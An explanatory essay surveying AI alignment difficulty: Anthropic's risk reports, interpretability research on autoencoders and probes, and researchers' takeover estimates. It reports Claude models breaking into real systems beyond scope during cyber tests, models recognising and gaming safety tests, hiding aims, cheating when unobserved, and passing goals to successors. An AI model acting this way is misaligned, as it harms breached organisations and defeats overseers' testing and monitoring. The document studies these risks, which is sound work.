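In Bowman's plan, the required standard of alignment rises over time. The first AI systems that can replace people in any remote job don't have to be perfectly aligned, because developers will not yet trust them with the most important decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. Before AI becomes substantially superhuman, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core of alignment or something almost as hard, such as corrigibility. Bowman hoped human-level AI systems would do most of that research.

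He also wanted Anthropic to prepare for the pessimistic case. If making such systems safe proved extremely difficult, the company would have to pause with no guarantee of when it could restart, which might threaten its survival. He had permission to publish, but wrote that nothing in the piece was a firm commitment and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), adapted from an internal document. He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, he would put alignment's difficulty at "trivial" or "steam engine" and expect them to succeed. He thought "Apollo" was still very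 possible and that little evidence so far counted against it.

His main reason was that people can still read a record of what a model did and tell whether it did anything wrong, so developers have not yet faced the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve.

Hubinger also returned to three ways in which training could produce a misaligned model, each of which he had given a chance of being a catastrophic problem in early 2024:

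| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a misaligned "persona", one of the many characters a model can play | 10–15% | No new figure; developers had met only the easy version |
| Training on long tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most concerning, and developers had barely met it |

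The improvement was in the source of risk that had worried him least. If the three sources are independent and his figures for the other two still stand, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic fell only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

Misaligned personas had been easy to spot because the models wrote out their bad intentions or did something as blatant as blackmail. Hubinger expected that more capable models could also play a superintelligent character that hides its aims. The third source is training on long tasks. An AI trained to run a company for years earns rewards for gaining money and influence, so it may develop long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training to protect those goals, and training would no longer correct them.

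These views put Hubinger in the harder part of the intermediate scenario. He was giving his own opinion, though he had discussed it with many colleagues.

### Replies to Hubinger

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one researcher who replied, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argued that developers can learn from repeated failures because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. He also argued that each aligned model can help oversee a successor that is only slightly smarter.

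Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between one model and the next keeps widening, so each step is harder to oversee than the last. He also thought a misaligned model would not have to take over by itself, because developers will probably use it to help design its successor, and it could secretly give the successor its own goals.

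Another commenter thought Hubinger was already too generous to current models. Hubinger had written that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. The commenter replied that Claude had come "not more than one millionth" of the way, because a model that plays a kind character well may have different preferences underneath. More behavioural tests can't settle this, since the two disagree about what good behaviour is evidence of. Hubinger answered that his whole point was that people should not conclude from Claude's good behaviour that alignment will stay easy.

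Jan Leike had grown more optimistic by 2026, but he shared the concern about what comes next. Transformer quotes him as saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman.

### Amodei's "good" odds

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected both the idea that AI systems cannot turn dangerous unprompted and the idea that training will inevitably make them seek power. He did not think misalignment was "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he considered it a real risk that would take serious work to address. If people act decisively and carefully, he wrote, "our odds are good".

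That also fits the intermediate scenario. Transformer reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The remaining 75% is consistent with good odds, but the estimate doesn't show how hard he thinks alignment is.

He gave a reason to distrust good test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its internal state to make it believe nobody was testing it. In the invented example, this would make a pass more likely in the pessimistic scenario, so a pass would be weaker evidence against that scenario.

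Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his own website. He wrote "Anthropic's view" when he discussed transparency laws and "I" when he discussed the odds, so the essay doesn't give a company estimate. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei labelled pessimists "quasi-religious" without engaging with their arguments, and that he considered only modest gains in AI capability.

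### The official risk ratings

Anthropic's formal reports address a narrower question, which is how likely its current models are to take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low rather than very low".

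The company said it made the change because it had become more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

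In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate problem from a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. These results are evidence against the optimistic scenario. The four earlier cases are weaker evidence, because a model that believed it was in a simulation may not have meant to break into anything real.

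A rating of "low" is compatible with all three scenarios because it covers today's models under today's safeguards. Even if alignment is impossible, a model too weak to get around its safeguards poses little risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on such weakness. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the argument. The claim will be harder to defend as models become more capable, even if alignment research is going well.

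Anthropic also argues that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger wording, provided that no single mistake would undermine them all. Anthropic lists two such possible mistakes among the report's limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

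Outside reviews add some support. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the February rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence again rests partly on good behaviour. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

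### Which scenario, and what would raise the alarm

Anthropic did not choose a scenario or give odds for the three in any of these documents. Its most direct official statement is in *When AI builds itself*, which its research institute published in mid-2026. The company wrote that one of the things it is least certain about is how the alignment problem gets solved, "or not", if AI systems start to build their own successors. Well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or today's rare cases of misalignment might grow with each generation until people lose control. Anthropic added that people might be unable to build tools to tell which was happening.

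Anthropic has not been specific about what would make it raise the alarm either. In 2023, it wrote that a failure to develop better safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, but it didn't specify which techniques would have to fail or for how long. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

Amodei wanted "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" before governments took much stronger action. He accepted a lower standard of evidence for Anthropic itself, which he said should bear significant costs if there is a credible risk. He wanted more evidence for laws because they also bind people who doubt the danger, and because calls for extreme measures without evidence cause a backlash.

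Strong evidence of danger might not be enough to make Anthropic stop, because its decision also depends on what its rivals do. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks that stopping alone would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which developer is ahead.

Waiting for concrete danger could fail in the worst version of the pessimistic scenario, where the danger appears only once AI is too powerful to stop. Anthropic's 2023 rule allows for this by putting the burden of proof on optimists, whereas Amodei's standard for governments puts it on those who want to intervene.

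Anthropic defends its openness to all three scenarios as a "portfolio approach". Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, the company pursues research that would help in the intermediate scenario and also collects evidence that could justify raising an alarm in the pessimistic one. A company that committed to one scenario too early might neglect work that turned out to be essential.

Critics want more commitment or a stronger warning. *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that the difficulty of alignment would decide policy. Clear evidence that it is about as hard as the Apollo program would justify a huge increase in funding, and clear evidence that it is more like P vs NP would justify an enforced pause. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, agreed with Anthropic's decision to warn about self-improving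 AI but argued that the company had understated the danger. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* was more positive about the August risk report, finding some of the disclosures alarming but crediting the company for publishing them when it did not have to.

Uncertainty justifies funding several kinds of research better than it justifies withholding odds. Anthropic could give its three scenarios odds of, say, 20%, 60% and 20% and keep the same portfolio, much as Christiano published low odds for ARC's most ambitious goals and kept working towards them. Outsiders could then see which events changed the company's estimates. After the cybersecurity incidents, they learned that Anthropic considered its current models riskier, but not whether it now thought alignment was harder.

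## Interpretability goals and their reduction, 2023–2026

Anthropic hoped in 2023 that researchers could tell a safe model from a dangerous one by looking inside it. The most ambitious version of this idea is to explain everything a network computes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compare this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

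Interpretability might also expose a model's hidden aims. A deceptive model can give its developers every answer they hope for, but it still has to compute those answers, and someone who could follow the computation would see the deception. An explanation of the model must be nearly complete to be reassuring, because the deception could be in the unexplained part. Wentworth's plan needs a similar ability to read a network's concepts, whereas ARC wants explanations that people never have to read.

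### How sparse autoencoders work

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Each number is the output of one unit, and many of these units are called neurons. Early work on image models found some neurons that each represented a single concept, such as a car wheel, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different, overlapping combination of neurons for each concept.

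A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record an activation **x**, say a list of 4,000 numbers.
2. An encoder turns **x** into a much longer list of, say, 100,000 numbers *f*ᵢ, most of them zero.
3. A decoder has a fixed list of 4,000 numbers, **d**ᵢ, for each *f*ᵢ. It multiplies each **d**ᵢ by its *f*ᵢ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, **x̂** = Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ.
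4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (how many *f*ᵢ are not zero)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy **x** perfectly in countless uninformative ways. If λ is 0.001, a reconstruction that uses 50 of the *f*ᵢ with an error of 0.10 has a loss of 0.15. Using 200 might cut the error to 0.08 but would raise the loss to 0.28, so training favours the sparser reconstruction.

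Each **d**ᵢ is a "feature", a direction in the model's activations that researchers hope matches one concept, and *f*ᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. To name a feature, people or an AI system look at the passages in which *f*ᵢ is large and guess what they have in common. One feature in an Anthropic model seemed to stand for genres of music that express discontent. Concepts are not part of the training objective, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with.

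### The hopes of 2023–2025 and the 2027 target

Anthropic reported promising results on a small one-layer model in 2023. The next year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

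Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, gave an early warning about how much the features left out. When researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, Bushnaq wrote, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining how features interact requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the loss worse. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, thought this seemed true but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

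In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He wanted something like a brain scan that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

His optimism came from recent results. Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace how features combine into "circuits". When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

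Amodei's forecast was less ambitious than his company's target. He would "bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so reliable interpretability might come years after the systems that most needed it. He called this a race and wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use some of that time for interpretability, but even two years would not cover the gap between 2027 and 2030.

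It is also hard to tell whether the target has been met. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so there is no direct way to check whether a tool detects most of them.

### Simple probes beat the autoencoders

DeepMind's team had published its disappointing results the month before. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders could ever help with hard tasks such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that simpler tools could not do. For their test, they chose recognising harmful user requests, including disguised ones.

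The simpler tool was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. A probe built on an SAE works the same way but uses one or a few features instead of the raw activation.

Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with disguises that were not in the training data. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one that only asked for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

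Instead, the linear probe did better than the SAE probes on the unfamiliar requests. The team measured the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

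The SAEs also seem to have discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's performance on the unfamiliar requests fell by about 0.05.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, which had helped the team clean its data. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. Harmful intent also might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse than the probe on this task and still work on others.

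Smith and colleagues changed course because other studies had similar results and clear successes were rare. They would not have done so over this result alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in a dataset. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. However, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by promising results that vanished once they found a strong simple method for comparison.

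DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. The results were encouraging for linear probing, another form of interpretability, because probes take little enough compute to monitor models in everyday use.

### What Nanda thinks interpretability can assure

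In the introduction to a September 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead". Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. By 2025 he doubted that any existing line of research would produce such safeguards for superintelligence. Researchers have good evidence of danger if they find a mechanism for deception, but they learn little if they find none, because their tools may have missed it. Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, partly because he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

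He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer of defence among several. Even a fairly weak tool can be valuable in that role if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards, unlike copies of one model, which share blind spots.

That December, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The paper responds to the objection that this is just giving up with "Maybe?", and concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is. The team now picks a "proxy task", a measurable test related to a safety problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

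Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ability to recognise safety tests had helped bring its measured rate of misbehaviour down to 0%. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method, and the researchers succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The 8% figure may not be exact, since the edit could have encouraged bad behaviour in other ways, but Google DeepMind doubts that it did.

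One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that requiring researchers to explain in advance how their work will have an impact steers them away from important discoveries. The team agreed that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but thought too many were already doing so.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared testing a model's behaviour to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who understand why a safety method works, rather than only that it has worked so far, are more likely to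 notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

Gao's evidence came from training models to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's internal connections to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a particular task did not need. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour had involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

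OpenAI trained these small models from scratch, so the result does not show that anyone can explain an existing large model. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says it has a long way to go. Gao hoped that it could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 predecessor of today's models, and that studying that model would help with interpreting GPT-2. He admitted that a full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible", and did not estimate the odds of success.

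A commenter doubted that the goal made sense, because no one can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of an answer requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Another commenter thought the pragmatic approach can achieve less at best. If developers use a signal from inside the model to correct its behaviour, they may train the model to hide the signal.

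In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the pessimists more strongly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer model designs. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, and the failures of SAEs are weaker evidence about the prospects of full understanding.

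Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the field's success. testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but recalled that interpretability was supposed to predict behaviour in situations nobody had met before. A label based on the text that usually activates a neuron may be wrong in such situations. Knowing what each neuron detects also only partly explains what billions of connections do together.

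### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had meanwhile found a more direct way to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. They rewarded both copies according to how accurate the reconstruction was. The method produces text that anyone can read instead of an SAE's list of features.

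During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to support such findings with other methods, because the training rewards descriptions that are useful for reconstruction, whether or not they are true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the original model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

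In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had shifted away from trying to fully understand networks over the past year. It now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of detail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

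Much of Lindsey's case concerns current needs. Anthropic's team shares Pachocki's concern that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models misbehave, as it did after the year's cybersecurity incidents. It already monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

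### Odds, time or a new definition of success

The setbacks with SAEs made DeepMind's team think the original goal was less likely to be achieved, though the team never gave a numerical estimate and did not rule it out. Shorter timelines played a smaller part. The team valued work that would be useful if AGI came within two to five years, but said it would still want frequent tests of progress if AGI were 20 years away. At Anthropic, the difficulty of a complete account is also a reason to doubt the original goal. The need for better monitors is a separate reason for the shift, since it makes near-term work more urgent even if full understanding is no less likely than before.

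The clearest change is in what counts as success. In 2021 the goal was a readable account of the whole network, and in April 2025 it was a tool that reliably detects most problems. By December 2026 Anthropic was working on monitors that help alongside other safeguards. If a researcher gave these goals a 5%, 30% and 90% chance of success, she could sound far more optimistic by switching from the first to the last, without learning anything new about neural networks. Achieving the easier goal would also do less to make AI safe, so she might not think interpretability any more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

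Whether Anthropic has missed its target depends partly on what "by 2027" means. If it means the start of the year, less than a month remained when Lindsey wrote, and a tool that reliably detected most problems could surely have served as a main line of defence. If it means the end of the year, Anthropic has about 13 months left, which falls within the period when Lindsey expects the new work to pay off.

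## Estimates for the whole field and their dependence on effort, 2019–2026

An estimate for one agenda leaves out the other ways AI could turn out to be safe. Some researchers have instead estimated the overall chance of a good outcome, whether through research, government action or luck. Most of their figures are probabilities of takeover or catastrophe. In 2019 researchers usually gave a single probability, but by 2025 some gave several, for different levels of effort by companies and governments.

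### What "by default" meant in 2019

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the interviewer asks Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, how likely things are to go well by default, without "additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He answers "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", and adds that 90% feels far too confident.

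In the published summary, the 90% applied to a narrower claim, that AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) do nothing extra. The two claims may not be equally likely, because AI could go badly without killing everyone. Shah later preferred the narrower wording. He wrote that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

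Shah's "by default" included safety work by ordinary AI researchers. He expected problems to appear gradually and these researchers to fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that kills everyone. He pointed out that a great deal of research on fairness followed once somebody noticed that AI systems could be unfair. He also thought that companies and countries would see racing as a bad choice, since being slightly ahead is not worth a higher risk of extinction.

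He was much more worried about a sudden jump, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within a week. In that case he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he trusted this figure even less than the 10%. If both figures are right, the chance of a sudden jump is at most about 14%, because 70% of 14% is already about 10%.

*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all the interviewees expected AI to develop without sudden jumps, and several expected people to fix problems as they came up. Gleave gave about a 10% chance that alignment is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would suggest, but worried that AI researchers cared more about flashy results than reliable systems. Hanson thought AGI was probably centuries away. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor the problem, because he expected most early work to be wasted.

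Bergal had the impression that MIRI expected developers to patch the visible symptom and release the system again. She said economists or sociologists might judge such questions better than safety researchers.

AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so their answers do not represent what the field believed. Two years later, five MIRI researchers put the chance of failure at between 66% and 98%. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used 17 interviews with AI safety experts to gather a wider range of views and learn which beliefs are consensus, contested or fringe, since many of them are not written down.

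### Christiano's figures since 2019

In 2019, Christiano estimated, in Shah's summary, that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut that reduction to 5%. Christiano also expected more people to take the problem seriously later. He reasoned in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) that the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism, so people who were not worried then might become worried as AI approached human level.

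Some readers of Shah's summary objected that the 10% was easy to mistake for a probability. For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be robust or fragile. In a robust world, the future is worth 100 if AI goes well, and AI has a 5% chance of ruining it. In a fragile world, the future is worth only 10 because other dangers will probably ruin it anyway, and AI has a 60% chance of ruining it. AI risk then lowers the expected value of the future from 55 to 49.5, a 10% reduction. But the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is 32.5%, because the fragile world is as likely as the robust one but adds little to the expected value.

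In 2021 Christiano guessed that misaligned AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, up from his earlier estimate of about 10%. In 2023 he gave a 22% probability of AI takeover, which he distinguished from extinction. In 2026 his probability of takeover was similar to the 20–30% chance he gave that existing alignment methods would break down. The two earlier estimates measure lost value and the two later ones measure the probability of takeover, so the four figures can't be read as a steady rise from 10%. The two takeover probabilities are close.

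Shah, who moved to DeepMind, also seems to have kept a middle position. In a later interview, he said he was troubled by the ways things could go wrong but not convinced there were very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

### Luck and bad preparation in 2023

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described how a company might try to align very powerful AI soon if waiting could let a less careful rival release dangerous AI first. When he published the talk, he added that if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, there was "something like 10-20% chance" of a takeover.

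He regretted sounding "way too blasé". His own estimate had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low to him, and he spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people. He also saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, and left preventing that situation to others. On reflection he found the risk totally unacceptable, and thought a company should follow the plan only if society had already failed badly to coordinate.

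Shlegeris thought people should perhaps aim for a risk of about 1%. Companies could spend a decade automating research and development instead of letting the economy grow explosively within a year, and they could demand much better arguments that their systems were safe. He still expected that something riskier than his plan would probably happen, so his 10–20% was neither his forecast nor the best he thought people could do.

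The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity could hope only to die with dignity. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field barely grew and nobody had a surprising insight. He thought roughly human-level AI might be easy to align, though it might also be "fiendishly hard". If it was easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with research, computer security and making the case for regulation.

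In his experience, successful projects usually look messy from close up. For example, a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. He thought each of three objections was less than 50% likely to be right: that AI might pass human level too quickly, that capable AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and that a few misaligned systems might do decisive damage even when aligned ones outnumber them.

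If each objection has a 40% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%, which leaves a substantial risk of disaster. Karnofsky did not want anyone to relax, because he thought the outcome was uncertain enough for extra work to make a large difference.

### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, made the dependence on effort explicit. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, ordered by how much political will there is to reduce the risk.

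| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | Limited computing power |
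| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The overall risk is the average of the risks under each plan, weighted by how likely each plan is. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore cut the overall risk by 6.8 points, even if nobody learned anything new about alignment. He thought people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

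In Transformer, Greenblatt sums up his view as "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, similarly thought in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but would not happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Dalrymple's much lower estimate

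Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, which made him hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones.

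Using the middle of each range, Dalrymple's estimated odds of extinction fell from about 9:11 to about 1:14. By Bayes' theorem, making that change on the new evidence alone means judging the evidence about 12 times as likely if humanity survives as if it does not. Good behaviour in tests can hardly be that informative if a dangerous model would also behave well in them. The drop makes sense if Dalrymple believes that models' current behaviour reveals a lot about what they will do later, or if he changed his mind about other things at the same time.

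Leike and Hubinger had also been impressed by recent models, but both warned that the hardest problems would come with superhuman systems. Dalrymple revised his estimate before that summer's reports that AI models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Greenblatt's overall figure in August 2026

Those incidents surprised Greenblatt. A summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) gives his probability of some form of AI takeover by 2040 as roughly 35–40%. That is about five times his figure for Plan A and half his figure for Plan E. The comparison is rough because the overall figure has a deadline and a slowdown could push a takeover past 2040.

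Greenblatt's reasons are relevant to the 2019 disagreement about whether developers would fix problems or patch them. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies find cases of cheating and train against them, which teaches a model some honesty. But training also rewards any cheating that nobody notices, so a model could learn to cheat only when people can't find out, while its record would look better every year.

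Since early 2025 he had expected models to misbehave less often while their worst actions became more serious. He thought this had roughly happened, except that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed more of several kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, and hacking during tests was more common than he had expected.

Patel, the host, asked how anyone could disprove a theory in which things keep looking better while the danger grows. Greenblatt answered that worse test scores would worry him more, so better ones are some evidence of progress. But he discounted the scores because models probably recognise most of the tests. He was more interested in how models behave on tasks at the limit of their abilities, where he had often seen them cheat.

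He found it quite plausible that ordinary work would suffice, with companies fixing each problem, checking that the fix addressed its cause, and publishing enough for outsiders to judge. This would cost money and slow them down. He could easily imagine a situation that was "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged in practice", much as governments had mishandled COVID. He also described a case in which effort inside companies would not be enough. Well-aligned AI researchers would take over the safety work, then report that they could not solve the problem at the current speed and needed governments to slow AI down.

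### The AI Futures Project's "Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Like Greenblatt's Plan A, it relies on international cooperation and about ten extra years. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI self-improvement, open their AI research to inspection and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then help solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence in 2040.

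Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. It also says the pause cannot safely last for many decades, because treaties tend to collapse, a country could secretly train AI on the about 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find, and better technology will eventually make dangerous AI possible on much smaller computers. Extra time therefore lowers the risk only up to a point.

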